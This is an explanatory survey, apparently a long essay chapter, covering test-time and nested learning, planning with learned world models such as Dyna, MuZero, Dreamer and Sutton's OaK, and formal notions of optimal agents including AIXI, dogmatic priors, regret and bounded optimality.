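Test-time training updates some of a model's weights while the model reads. The model predicts the next tokens of a long document, measures its errors and takes a training step, so some of the document's content is stored in its weights instead of its context. Usually, those weights are reset to their starting values before the next document. This limits the damage from the updates, but the model also loses what it learned from the document.

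Nested learning, which Google researchers proposed in 2025, updates different parts of a network at different speeds. Some parts change every few tokens to adapt to recent input, while others change rarely and hold long-term knowledge. The idea resembles Sutton's fast and slow weights, except that the designers set the speeds for whole blocks of the network instead of having the system learn one for each weight. The researchers tested it on language models with up to about 1.3 billion weights.

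### From separate methods to one agent

Researchers have tested these methods on larger models only over short sequences of tasks, and the longest tests used small networks.

| Method | Size of the system | Longest test |
|---|---|---|
| Continual backpropagation | Image networks of up to 18 layers | 5,000 ImageNet tasks, or about 15 million updates |
| Stream-X | Small networks for games and robots | 200 million frames of each Atari game (20 million steps with changing friction) |
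| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 1.3 billion weights | 1,824 passages, with one update for each |
| RL compared with imitation (*RL's Razor*) | 3 billion (language), 7 billion (robot) | One new task at a time |
| Self-distillation | 7 billion, or 14 billion on a single task | Three skills in a row |

An agent that learned throughout its working life would need both scale and duration. Meinert and colleagues list ten properties that such an agent should ideally have, including stability together with plasticity, fixed limits on memory and computation, memory that lasts a lifetime, and the ability to learn a model of the world and plan with it. They know of no published evaluation in which one agent had all ten, although existing methods may fully achieve some separately.

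They also want to test these properties in one uninterrupted life, with no resets and no signal that a task has changed. Most of the experiments above were easier. Dohare and colleagues reset the network's output weights at the start of each ImageNet task. Luo and colleagues' method needs a signal when a task ends to determine which weights to protect. The Stream-X agent received no warning when the friction changed, but its simulated ant returned to a standard starting position after every episode.

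## Planning with a learned model of the world

Meinert and colleagues' ten properties include learning a model of the world and planning with it. Planning means using a model to compare courses of action before acting. A planner must be able to predict the outcome of each course of action and rank those outcomes.

A trained reflex chooses an action without predicting its result. Once the can-collecting robot's estimates have settled, it walks to the kitchen because walking has the higher stored value. Learning that the kitchen is locked today would not change its choice, but a planner could add that fact to its model and stay in the hall.

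It is harder to tell whether a language model that reasons in words is planning. A model that writes "deleting this file would break the program, so I'll move it" is planning, because it has predicted an outcome and compared actions. Another model might write a list of steps that it is only recalling from its training text. The words alone may not show which is happening, but one can change the situation so that the usual steps fail and see whether the model changes them.

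According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people use the term "world model" for video generators, learned simulators and several other things. Here it means a learned model that predicts what would follow from an agent's possible actions.

### Dyna

*Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) presented Dyna, a family of designs in which an agent learns from simulated steps as well as real ones. The version based on Q-learning repeats four operations.

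1. The agent acts and observes the reward and the next state.
2. It updates its estimate for that action, as the can-collecting robot did.
3. It records in its model what followed from the action.
4. Several times over, it picks a state and action it has tried before, asks the model what would follow, and applies the same update to the imagined step.

After two rounds, the robot had tried everything once, so its model would be complete. One imagined walk would then raise the estimate for walking on from 0 to 2.25, above the estimate of 1 for picking up the cans in the hall. The robot would then prefer the kitchen from round 3, rather than from round 5 as it did without planning. If it kept imagining, its estimates would approach the true values without another real step.

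In a world this simple, the model is just a table of remembered steps, so imagining a step is the same as replaying one. A model does more than replay when it can predict steps the agent has never taken. A model can also become wrong when the world changes. If someone moves the cans out of the kitchen, the robot will keep imagining that walking there leads to a reward until a real visit corrects the model.

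In Sutton's *First Results With Dyna*, planning happens in the background. The system has already used imagined steps to improve its policy, so it can act on what it perceives without stopping to plan. Other systems search when they have to choose an action, which researchers call decision-time planning.

### MuZero

AlphaZero planned at decision time, but people gave it the rules of each game. Its successor, MuZero, had to learn a substitute for them. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe a model with three parts:

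- s⁰ = h(observations) turns the recent screens or board positions into a hidden state, which is a set of numbers.
- rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ) takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
- pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ) gives a probability for each next action and an estimate of the value.

MuZero chooses a move by running a tree search like AlphaZero's, but inside the hidden states. In training, it takes a stretch of real play, applies g for five steps, using the actions that were actually taken, and learns to predict the real rewards, the later returns, and the move probabilities that the search recommended at each step.

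This training does not require the hidden state to hold enough information to redraw the screen, or to match the true state of the game. If the scenery in an Atari game has no effect on the score, the model can ignore it. The original version predicts a single outcome for each action, so it cannot represent chance.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, and it beat the best earlier system, which had no model, on 42 of them. It needed 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of play at 60 frames a second. A second version, which reran its search on positions from old games using its newest network, reached a median of 731% with 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play.

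Planning helped MuZero more in Go than in Atari. In Go, MuZero kept improving as its search time rose from the tenth of a second per move used in training to ten seconds, and it did as well as a search that used the real rules. In Atari, extra search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations. MuZero played well even with one simulation, which meant choosing moves from its learned policy without looking ahead. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had already learned the benefits of search during training, much as in Dyna.

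Later studies found that the model is quite limited. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained dozens of MuZero agents on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. The model's value predictions got worse the more a policy differed from the one that had collected the data. This is a serious weakness because planning is meant to improve on the current policy. MuZero gets around it partly because its search favours actions to which its policy network already assigns high probability, and the model is more accurate for those actions.

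Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, added a network that turned MuZero's hidden states back into pictures. In Go and Gomoku, the predicted boards stayed close to the real ones even over long sequences. In the Atari games, the predicted pictures drifted from the real ones after about five steps, the length used in training, and small moving objects such as the ball blurred or vanished. The search could correct many of these errors, but very large searches made play worse.

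### Dreamer

Danijar Hafner's Dreamer systems learn from experience simulated by their models, as Dyna does. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, whose world model learns to compress each observation and to predict the next compressed observation and the reward. An actor network chooses actions inside this model for 16 imagined steps at a time, and a critic network estimates the return beyond those steps. In the real environment, the actor chooses actions without search.

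Unlike MuZero, Dreamer also has to reconstruct its observations from their compressed version. Removing this task's influence on the model reduced performance sharply, and by more than removing the influence of rewards. Dreamer's model therefore learns mostly from predicting observations. Using the same settings throughout, Dreamer outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks.

Dreamer's best-known test was to find a diamond in the video game Minecraft. This requires obtaining a chain of 12 items and takes an experienced player about 20 minutes. Every Dreamer agent found a diamond within 100 million steps, using no human data, although the researchers had made blocks easier to break.

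Dreamer 4, the newest version that Hafner lists, attempted a harder form of the task. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without access to the game. It learned first to predict the video and then to imitate the players, and finally improved through reinforcement learning inside its own model. It found diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long episodes.

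| System and task | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero, Atari | 20 billion frames per game (over 10 years) | Median of 2,041% of human score |
| MuZero with repeated search, Atari | 200 million frames per game (39 days) | Median of 731% |
| Dreamer 3, Atari | 200 million frames per game (39 days) | Better than MuZero |
| Dreamer 3, Minecraft | 100 million steps of its own play (58 days) | Every agent found a diamond |
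| Dreamer 4, Minecraft | 2,541 hours of human play (106 days) | Diamonds in 0.7% of episodes |

The two Minecraft results are not directly comparable, because Dreamer 4 used an ordinary mouse and keyboard and could not practise in the game. A robot that might break something while practising has a similar limitation. Dreamer 4 is weak evidence for learning from experience in Silver and Sutton's sense, because all its real data came from people, but it is better evidence for planning. The agent obtained an iron pickaxe, a late step towards the diamond, in 29% of episodes, and training in imagination gave the largest improvement over imitation at the hardest steps.

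People could also play inside the model. They completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model. The newer model's memory covered only 9.6 seconds, though, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed by themselves.

### Why long plans fail

A model that predicts each step correctly 99% of the time predicts 100 steps in a row correctly only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To get all 100 right 90% of the time, it would have to be right 99.9% of the time at each step. Getting a diamond in Minecraft takes about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. To predict the results of all of them correctly even half the time, a model could make only about one error per 35,000 steps on average.

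This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the plan. That is too pessimistic, because some errors, such as a blurred score display, may not matter. An agent that replans after every real step also needs predictions only accurate enough to pick the right next action. Both MuZero and Dreamer look a few steps ahead and rely on a value estimate for later rewards. This works when the agent has enough experience to learn accurate value estimates, but it helps less with a goal the agent has never pursued.

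### Predicting whole courses of action

Someone planning a trip to another city thinks "take a taxi to the airport, then fly" and predicts the result of each part as a whole, without imagining each muscle movement. In reinforcement learning, such a part is called an option. It consists of a rule for where it can start, a policy to follow, and a rule for when to stop. Planning with options is a form of temporal abstraction.

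The model of an option skips the steps in between. For an option o that starts in state s and lasts k steps, it predicts the discounted reward along the way, r(s, o), and where the option will end. The value of choosing it is

Q(s, o) = r(s, o) + E[ γᵏ v(s′) ]

where s′ is the state in which it stops and E is the average over the possible endings. Suppose the walk to the robot's kitchen takes 10 steps instead of one. The option "go to the kitchen" earns nothing on the way, so its value is 0.9¹⁰ × 10, or about 3.5. That still beats the 2 cans in the hall, and the robot can work it out with one prediction instead of ten. With a walk of 16 steps, the value falls to 1.85 and the robot should stay where it is.

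Options can also reduce compounding errors. Five options of 20 steps each cover the same 100 steps. If the model predicts each option's ending correctly 95% of the time, the whole plan is right 77% of the time. But if it predicts each ending by chaining 20 one-step predictions, each is right only 82% of the time, and the plan is back at 37%. The agent therefore has to learn each option's ending directly, by carrying the option out. The option's policy must also correct small slips, so that a robot that drifts towards the wall still reaches the kitchen.

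The hard part is deciding which options to have. A person chose "go to the kitchen" for the robot. Javed gives the example of elite athletes, who often have private names, or no names at all, for very specific movements, so nobody else could have given them those abstractions.

### The Alberta Plan and OaK

In 2022, Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta set out a 12-step research programme called the Alberta Plan. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton says its second step, continual deep learning, is almost the most important, because it would let an agent keep its model of the world up to date. The second half of the plan is about finding the right abstractions.

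OaK, short for "options and knowledge", is Sutton's design for such an agent. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), a summary from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, lists three special features: every component learns continually, every weight has its own learned step size, and the agent keeps creating new abstractions. It creates them in five steps:

1. It constructs a feature, a signal computed from its observations. For example, one signal might be high whenever the robot is beside a lift.
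2. It sets itself the sub-task of reaching a state where that feature is high, without giving up too much ordinary reward on the way.
3. It learns an option that solves the sub-task.
4. It learns a model of what the option leads to.
5. It plans with that model.

The agent can then use the results of planning to judge which features were useful, and build further features from those. The robot can learn that lifts matter without being told. It keeps the lift feature if options that end at the lift repeatedly appear in good plans, and can drop it otherwise.

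Continual backpropagation supplies a steady stream of new features, and researchers have made steps 2 to 5 work in small problems where people chose the features. They have not yet built a large network that learns continually without forgetting, or found a reliable way to identify features worth turning into sub-tasks. Sutton says that they have "a vision and inklings" of how to do all the steps.

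Oak Lab, Sutton and Javed's company, aims to build the whole architecture. Sutton describes its most ambitious goal as a mind that represents knowledge at every scale in the same form, from tiny movements to flying between cities, and keeps that knowledge consistent by itself. Every agent would have the same design but learn different things from its own experience.

The company aims to run a system with a trillion weights on 20 watts. Javed says this is impossible today, since storing that many weights in memory would probably take more than 20 watts, but he expects it to become possible within five to ten years. Sutton reasons that if efficiency doubles every 18 months, it will improve about a hundredfold in ten years, so a system that needs 2,000 watts now would reach the target by then. Javed also expects results to get worse before they get better, which he thinks is why large laboratories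 won't try this approach. If he is right, outsiders could learn little from poor early results about whether the approach works.

### Has nobody planned with a learned model?

In the same interview, Sutton said there are "no instances of learning the model and then planning with the model" in the field. He said AlphaGo and mathematical provers don't count because people already know the rules of Go and of proof. He acknowledged that someone might find a counterexample.

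Taken literally, the statement is false, because Sutton's own work contains a counterexample. The 1990 summary of Dyna describes a system that learned a world model on a navigation task and used it to plan the best routes. MuZero is a clearer case, because it searched through a learned model at every move and reached superhuman strength. Dreamer also counts if improving a policy on experience simulated by the model is planning, which is what Sutton called it when Dyna did it.

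Javed immediately narrowed the claim to "at least not with self-discovered abstractions", and added that people's models also predict further ahead than the next second or millisecond. The narrower claim is much stronger. MuZero does discover abstractions of a kind, since nobody specified what its hidden states should represent, but each imagined step covers only one action, so it doesn't abstract over time. Dreamer 4 did pursue longer sub-goals on the way to the diamond, but the researchers wrote and ordered them.

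Director, another of Hafner's systems, is a partial exception. It chooses its own sub-goals and learns to reach them, but its world model still predicts one step at a time. No one has yet demonstrated the kind of agent OaK is meant to produce, one that keeps inventing its own options, learns what each one leads to, and plans with them in a large, unfamiliar world.

### Must a capable agent have a world model?

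Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that under certain conditions an intelligent agent can't avoid building a model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that an agent can react to the world without building a model, because the world is its own best model.

Their agent receives a goal and picks actions to reach it. Goals can be sequences, such as "reach the workshop, then find an engineer", and the number of sub-goals in the sequence is the goal's depth. The agent may be imperfect. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Anyone who can watch which actions it picks for different goals can then estimate P, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

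√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1. The error is then at most 0.24 at depth 11 and at most 0.07 at depth 101. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore know its world more accurately.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets on the next 100 tries of some move. If it starts with action A, it succeeds if at most k of the tries have a certain result. If it starts with action B, it succeeds if more than k do. A good agent picks the likelier bet, so if it switches from B to A when k reaches about 70, the move must have that result about 70% of the time. The probability can therefore be worked out from the agent's choices, without looking inside it.

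The theorem makes strong assumptions: the environment has a finite number of states, the agent sees all of it, its rules never change, and every state can be reached from every other. The last assumption rules out permanent damage, and Sutton and Javed think a real agent can't count on fixed rules. The agent must also choose without randomness. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and see only part of the environment, and shows that success on a smaller set of goals is enough. Agents that choose at random must still learn about their world, though the model recovered from them is less accurate.

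Richens and colleagues also tested their method in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The theorem's guarantee did not apply to their agents because they failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered fairly accurate models of the environment from agents that performed well on average.

A second theorem limits the first. An agent that cares only about what happens immediately after its action needs no knowledge of the probabilities, because it can just take the best action for each goal. The first theorem also shows only that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan, so a very well-trained reflex could satisfy it too.

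### What this means for language models

The theorem applies to any agent that meets its conditions, however it was trained. A language model that could reliably reach goals that take many steps in some environment would have to contain a model of that environment, even if it had learned everything by imitating text. So learning by imitation doesn't prove that language models lack world models. Richens and colleagues cite studies that found implicit models, and even signs of planning, in networks that nobody had designed to plan.

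It is unclear whether today's models meet the conditions, and their record on long tasks is mixed. In *Continual Learning Exam*, Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 23% of whole tasks, about the rate expected of an agent with a 75% chance of passing each of the five levels. Good performance on single steps therefore shrinks over a long task, much as a world model's accuracy does. Failures could also come from missing knowledge or mistakes in execution, so the result measures more than planning. Because Claude Opus 5 failed some tasks completely, the theorem guarantees nothing about what it knows.

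The Dreamer 4 paper compared text and video more directly as sources of knowledge about a world. After training to imitate the same Minecraft players, Gemma 3, a model pretrained on text and images, obtained an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes, compared with 29% for Dreamer 4. Dreamer 4 did better even before its training in imagination, when both models only imitated the players. Learning to predict the game therefore seems to have been better preparation than pretraining on text and images, although Gemma had used far more data and computing power. But Gemma had to act without first reasoning in words, and it was much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the test is poor evidence of how well those models plan when they can reason first.

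### LeCun's alternative

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, agrees with Sutton that an intelligent agent needs a learned world model and that text alone won't supply it. Unlike Sutton, he proposed in 2022 that the agent should learn mainly by watching, as an infant does, with very little reinforcement learning.

In this design, one network turns each observation into an abstract summary, and another predicts how the summary will change after an action. Like MuZero, the system doesn't have to predict every pixel, so it can ignore details such as the movement of leaves. MuZero needs rewards to learn which details to keep, but this system doesn't. It chooses actions by searching for the sequence whose predicted result it estimates to be closest to the goal. It uses reinforcement learning mainly to correct the model or this estimate when a plan fails.

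Learning from video is practical because video is plentiful, while trial and error in the real world is slow and sometimes dangerous. Dreamer 4 provides some of the best evidence that a system can learn most of how a world works by watching, and needs only a little experience to learn what its own controls do. When Hafner and colleagues gave it all 2,541 hours of video but the players' actions for only 100 of them, it predicted the effects of actions nearly as well as a model that had seen every action. It also predicted them fairly well in two regions of the game for which it had seen video but no actions.

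Sutton could reply that this was still one game with fixed rules, and that an agent that only watches can't choose to test what it is unsure about. Dreamer 4 also used reinforcement learning for its final improvement, though only inside its model, where mistakes do no harm. The third version of Dreamer depended heavily on reconstructing its observations, which LeCun advises against. The best support for his proposal would be a system that learned from video without reconstructing it, planned by search, and solved long tasks that Dreamer could not.

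## What an optimal decision is

A planner picks the action with the best predicted outcome. That choice is only as good as the predictions, and an agent that learns from experience starts out not knowing how its environment works. Researchers therefore use "optimal" in several senses, and the table lists the main ones.

| Sense of "optimal" | What the agent must do |
|---|---|
| In a known environment | Get the highest expected return, given the true probabilities |
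| On average, given prior beliefs | Get the highest expected return averaged over all the environments it thinks possible |
| In the limit | Eventually act as well as an agent that knew the environment, whichever environment it is in |
| Low regret | Lose little reward in total while it learns |
| Bounded | Do as well as any program that the same computer could run |

In a known environment, the Bellman equation defines the best policy. If the environment is unknown, the best decision depends on what the agent believes. Suppose the can-collecting robot knows that the hall has 2 cans, but the kitchen could have 10 or none. If it gives each possibility a probability of 0.5, walking to the kitchen is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5 on average, so it should walk. If the kitchen is empty, the robot gets nothing when it could have had 2, but its decision was still the best one given its beliefs. If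 it had given 10 cans a probability of only 0.2, walking would have been worth 1.8 and it should have stayed in the hall.

### AIXI

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, averages in this way over every environment that a computer program could simulate. It is a mathematical ideal that no computer can run. In the version that Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, analyse, AIXI's beliefs are

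ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ), with w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

- aᵢ is the agent's action at step i, and eᵢ is what it then receives, an observation and a reward.
- ν (nu) is one possible environment, and ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) is the probability that it would respond to those actions in that way. The sum runs over all computable environments.
- K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates ν, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.
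- w(ν) is the weight AIXI gives to ν before it has seen anything. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe gets 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 20.
- ξ (xi) is the resulting mixture, which AIXI uses as its model of the world.

As AIXI gains experience, environments that predicted it badly lose weight and the others gain. AIXI then plans inside the mixture. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define it as the agent that always takes the action with the largest Q, where

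Q(h, a) = Σ ξ(e | h, a) [ (1 − γ) r + γ maxₐ′ Q(hae, a′) ]

Here h is everything that has happened so far, hae is h followed by action a and response e, and r is the reward in e. The sum runs over the possible responses. The factor 1 − γ keeps values between 0 and 1 when rewards lie in that range. This is the Bellman equation with the whole history in place of the state and the mixture in place of the true probabilities.

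AIXI needs no separate rule for exploring. If looking into the kitchen is likely to lead to better decisions later, the calculation already gives that action a higher value.

### What AIXI is proved to achieve

Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same average into a measure of intelligence in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) V(π, ν)

Υ (upsilon) is policy π's score, and V(π, ν) is its expected discounted return in environment ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one with a weight of 0.8 and a complicated one with a weight of 0.2. One policy earns 0.6 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complicated one, so it scores 0.50. A second policy earns 0.3 and 0.9, so it scores 0.42. The first policy counts as more intelligent even though it does far worse in the complicated environment.

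AIXI has the highest possible score. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Hutter and Legg, that no other agent gets a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by AIXI's prior. Another agent may still do better in any particular environment. AIXI's optimality follows almost directly from its definition, because Hutter defined it as the best policy for this mixture of environments.

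AIXI also learns to predict how much reward its own behaviour will bring. It doesn't necessarily learn the value of actions it never takes, and most of its problems come from this.

An older result showed that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has this property, however bad it is. Wherever another policy first acts differently, some computable environment gives full reward forever after the original policy's action and none after the other's. The other policy therefore does worse in at least one environment.

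### A prior that keeps the robot in the hall

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so AIXI's prior does too. This hardly matters for pure prediction, because changing the language adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. It can matter more for an agent, because an agent sees only the results of the actions it took, while a predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed.

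Leike and Hutter used this difference to build what they call a dogmatic prior. Suppose, for example, that the robot never has to stop, and that it earns 0.2 at every step in the hall but would earn 1 at every step in the kitchen. The dogmatic prior adds an environment to the robot's beliefs. This environment behaves exactly as the ordinary mixture predicts as long as the robot stays in the hall, but if the robot ever leaves, all rewards stop for ever.

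The construction gives the special environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2. With ε = 0.1, these weights become 0.909 and 0.091 when rescaled to add up to 1. Once the robot knows the hall's reward, it calculates as follows.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Value of staying | Value of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture | 0.091 | 0.2 | At most 1 |
| Leaving ends all reward | 0.909 | 0.2 | 0 |
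| Weighted average | | 0.2 | At most 0.091 |

The robot stays. The two hypotheses predict the same experience if it stays, so nothing it sees can change their weights, and it gets a reward of 0.2 for ever when it could have had 1. It would leave only if it expected very little reward from the hall.

The same construction works for any computable policy, as long as AIXI's expected reward from following it is more than ε. For example, AIXI could predict only a third of the bits correctly in a bit-prediction task, which is worse than tossing a coin.

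Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such a prior is unnatural, but it is hard to exclude by a rule. It still gives every computable environment some weight, and with ε = 0.1 a program from the original language needs at most four extra bits to run in the new one. If a rule allowed only languages that translate easily to and from some standard language, we would still have to choose the standard language.

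The Legg–Hutter score has the same weakness. In the example with two environments, equal weights would reverse the ranking, giving scores of 0.35 and 0.60. Leike and Hutter proved that any computable policy, even one that does nothing, comes close to the top score under some universal prior. AIXI with a dogmatic prior can come close to the bottom score under the ordinary prior. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

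### Optimal in the limit

A better prior would free the robot, but no fixed prior works everywhere. The proof uses a standard that doesn't depend on prior beliefs. Let V* be the value of the best policy from the agent's current position in the true environment, and V the value of the agent's own policy. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two versions:

- strong: V* − V approaches 0 as time goes on, in every environment in the class
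- weak: the average of V* − V over all steps so far approaches 0, in every environment in the class

A weakly optimal agent can go on making serious mistakes for ever, provided that they become rare enough.

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly optimal. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 and showed that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior over computable environments is weakly optimal. AIXI fails because it eventually stops exploring. Trying something new means giving up reward now, and AIXI does this only if it expects to gain more later. Once it is confident enough, no experiment meets that condition. But some computable environment will match everything AIXI has seen and give more reward for an action it no longer tries.

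Lattimore and Hutter then proved that no deterministic agent can be strongly optimal in every computable environment if the discount function is also computable. Suppose an agent has two buttons, "up", which always gives a reward of 0.5, and "down", which gives 0. With γ = 0.9, pressing "down" three times in a row reduces the agent's value from 0.5 to at most about 0.36. A strongly optimal agent must therefore stop doing this after some step T.

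Consider a second environment, identical to the first up to step T. After that, pressing down three times in a row unlocks a reward of 1 for the third press and every later press of down. The agent never discovers this reward, so its value stays at 0.5 or less, whereas always pressing down would be worth 0.9² = 0.81. To be strongly optimal in the first environment, the agent has to stop running the test it would need in the second.

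Lattimore and Hutter showed that no computable agent can achieve even weak optimality, which allows occasional tests. Given the agent's program, one can write an environment that runs a copy of it to compute the agent's next action, then gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. The agent gets 0 at every step, while a policy that always chose differently would get 1.

This environment is designed to defeat one particular agent and is about as complex as that agent. Lattimore and Hutter doubt that the world is usually so hostile, though they note that an environment containing another learning agent could lead to an arms race in complexity. Their theorem leaves open whether a program with access to true random numbers could be weakly optimal.

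For some agents that care a lot about the distant future, no policy can be weakly optimal, even an uncomputable one. If the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), half of the weight remaining at step t lies beyond step 2t. A worthwhile test that starts at step 1,000 could then last 1,000 steps, and one that starts at step 1 million could last a million. An agent that kept running such tests would lose too much reward to be weakly optimal.

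### Adding exploration

With ordinary discounting, an uncomputable agent can be weakly optimal if it never stops exploring. Lattimore and Hutter's agent has a list of all computable environments and acts as if the first one that fits its experience were the real one. At step n, it also has a 1/n chance of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log n steps. It needs bursts because isolated random actions could never reveal a reward that takes three presses to unlock.

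The agent then spends almost none of its time exploring in the long run. Over the first million steps, it starts about 14 bursts and explores for roughly 100 steps in total. But the guarantee implies little about any realistic length of time. With γ = 0.9, detecting every mistake that lowers value by more than 0.025 could take a 36-step test, and the bursts don't get that long until after 10¹⁵ steps. Even then, the random actions have to form the right sequence.

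Tor Lattimore later added exploration to a Bayesian agent. The resulting agent, BayesExp, is weakly optimal whatever language defines its prior. Leike and Hutter object that it has to take exploratory actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) studied another method, Thompson sampling. The agent picks an environment at random, weighted by its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. An agent with the dogmatic prior would sometimes pick an environment in which the kitchen is safe, and walk there. Leike proved that the value of Thompson sampling converges to that of the best policy, even in environments that involve chance.

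### Regret

An agent can be optimal in the limit and still do badly for any length of time first. Regret measures what it loses along the way:

regret after T steps = (expected total reward of the best policy) − (the agent's total reward)

In the first five rounds, the can-collecting robot picked up 2, 10, 2, 10 and 10 cans, or 34 in total. Always walking to the kitchen would have collected 50, so its regret was 16. If it kept trying the hall in one round out of ten forever, its regret would keep growing by an average of 0.8 cans per round. Researchers usually want sublinear regret, meaning that the average regret per round approaches zero.

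For Markov decision processes in which the agent can always get from any state to any other, Leike cites an algorithm by Auer and colleagues whose regret after t steps is at most about

d S √(A t)

apart from constants and logarithms. S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and d is the number of steps it takes on average to get between the two states that are furthest apart. With 20 states, 4 actions and d = 10, this is 400√t. The average loss per step is then at most 0.4 after a million steps and 0.04 after 100 million. For a video game played from the screen, S is so large that the bound is useless.

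Leike also proved that Thompson sampling has sublinear regret in a much wider class of environments, if the agent can recover from its mistakes. This condition is needed because no learner can guarantee low regret when one early action might end all reward and the learner has no way to tell which one. Optimality in the limit doesn't account for this problem, because it compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's current position. An agent in a trap it can't escape therefore counts as optimal.

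### Agents that are part of their world

AIXI also cannot represent itself, because it considers only computable environments and an environment that contained AIXI would not be computable. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, surveys the difficulties that arise when an agent is part of the world it models. Such an agent's model has to fit inside that world, and the agent has to reason about itself as one more physical system.

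*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends AIXI to such agents. Its agent assigns probabilities to whole universes that include the agent itself, and it predicts its own actions and observations. For these predictions to become accurate, the agent's prior must give some weight to the true universe, a condition called a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet because the true universe includes the agent's own behaviour, which depends on the prior. The paper meets it with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that can answer questions about programs that consult the same device.

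Embedding an agent in its environment can change which action is best. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate. Each copy does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. Standard game theory recommends refusing. Meulemans and colleagues' agent treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose, so it cooperates. Philosophers still dispute whether a rational agent should treat its choice as evidence in this way or consider only what the choice causes, so knowing the environment perfectly doesn't always settle which decision is optimal.

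Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, changes a different part of AIXI. It predicts from its history how much reward would follow each action, without modelling the environment or planning, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. With a small probability τ, it acts at random. Kim and Lee proved that its value eventually stays within ε of the best possible if τ is at most ε(1 − γ)/10 and its other settings meet similar conditions. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, at most one action in 1,000 can be random, and AIQI has to predict its reward over the next 66 steps.

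This is compatible with Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, because AIQI acts partly at random and has a small permanent loss. It is also compatible with Richens and colleagues' proof that general agents contain world models, because their proof recovers a model from an agent's choices across many goals, while AIQI pursues a single reward.

AIQI also needs a grain of truth, and the known way to provide one is again a reflective oracle. AIQI can also go wrong when it learns from another agent's record, because it learns which actions were best for that agent. Kim and Lee acknowledge that theories of this kind set aside catastrophic forgetting by assuming a perfect learner. Such theories describe what an agent should aim for without helping a neural network achieve it.

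### The best program for a given computer

An actual agent has a limited memory and has to act in time. In 1995, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed judging it by a standard called bounded optimality:

best program = the program l, among those that machine M can run, with the largest V(l, M, E)

V is the expected performance of machine M running program l in environments E. Performance depends partly on how long the program takes to decide, so a chess program that finds a brilliant move after its clock has run out does badly. A machine with a finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must be the best. But nobody has a practical way to find it for a complicated environment, and the agent can't work it out without using up the resources it needs to act.

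Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis is that in many decision problems, "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment" (quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022) already described its agents as interacting with a vastly more complex world. In Sequoia's interview, Sutton calls the hypothesis obvious because the world contains many other agents. He concludes that no agent can claim to be optimal, and that because its approximations will be severe, it has to keep learning.

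Even when the world doesn't change, a small agent can do better by refitting its knowledge to the place where it happens to be. Suppose the robot moves every few months between two buildings with 2 cans in each hall. One kitchen always has 10 cans and the other has none, but the robot can't tell the buildings apart and has room for only one kitchen estimate. Its best fixed policy is always to walk to the kitchen, which is worth 9 in the building with the full kitchen and 0 in the other, or 4.5 on average. If it relearns its estimate after each move, it gets close to 9 in the first building and 2 in the second, or about 5.5 on average.

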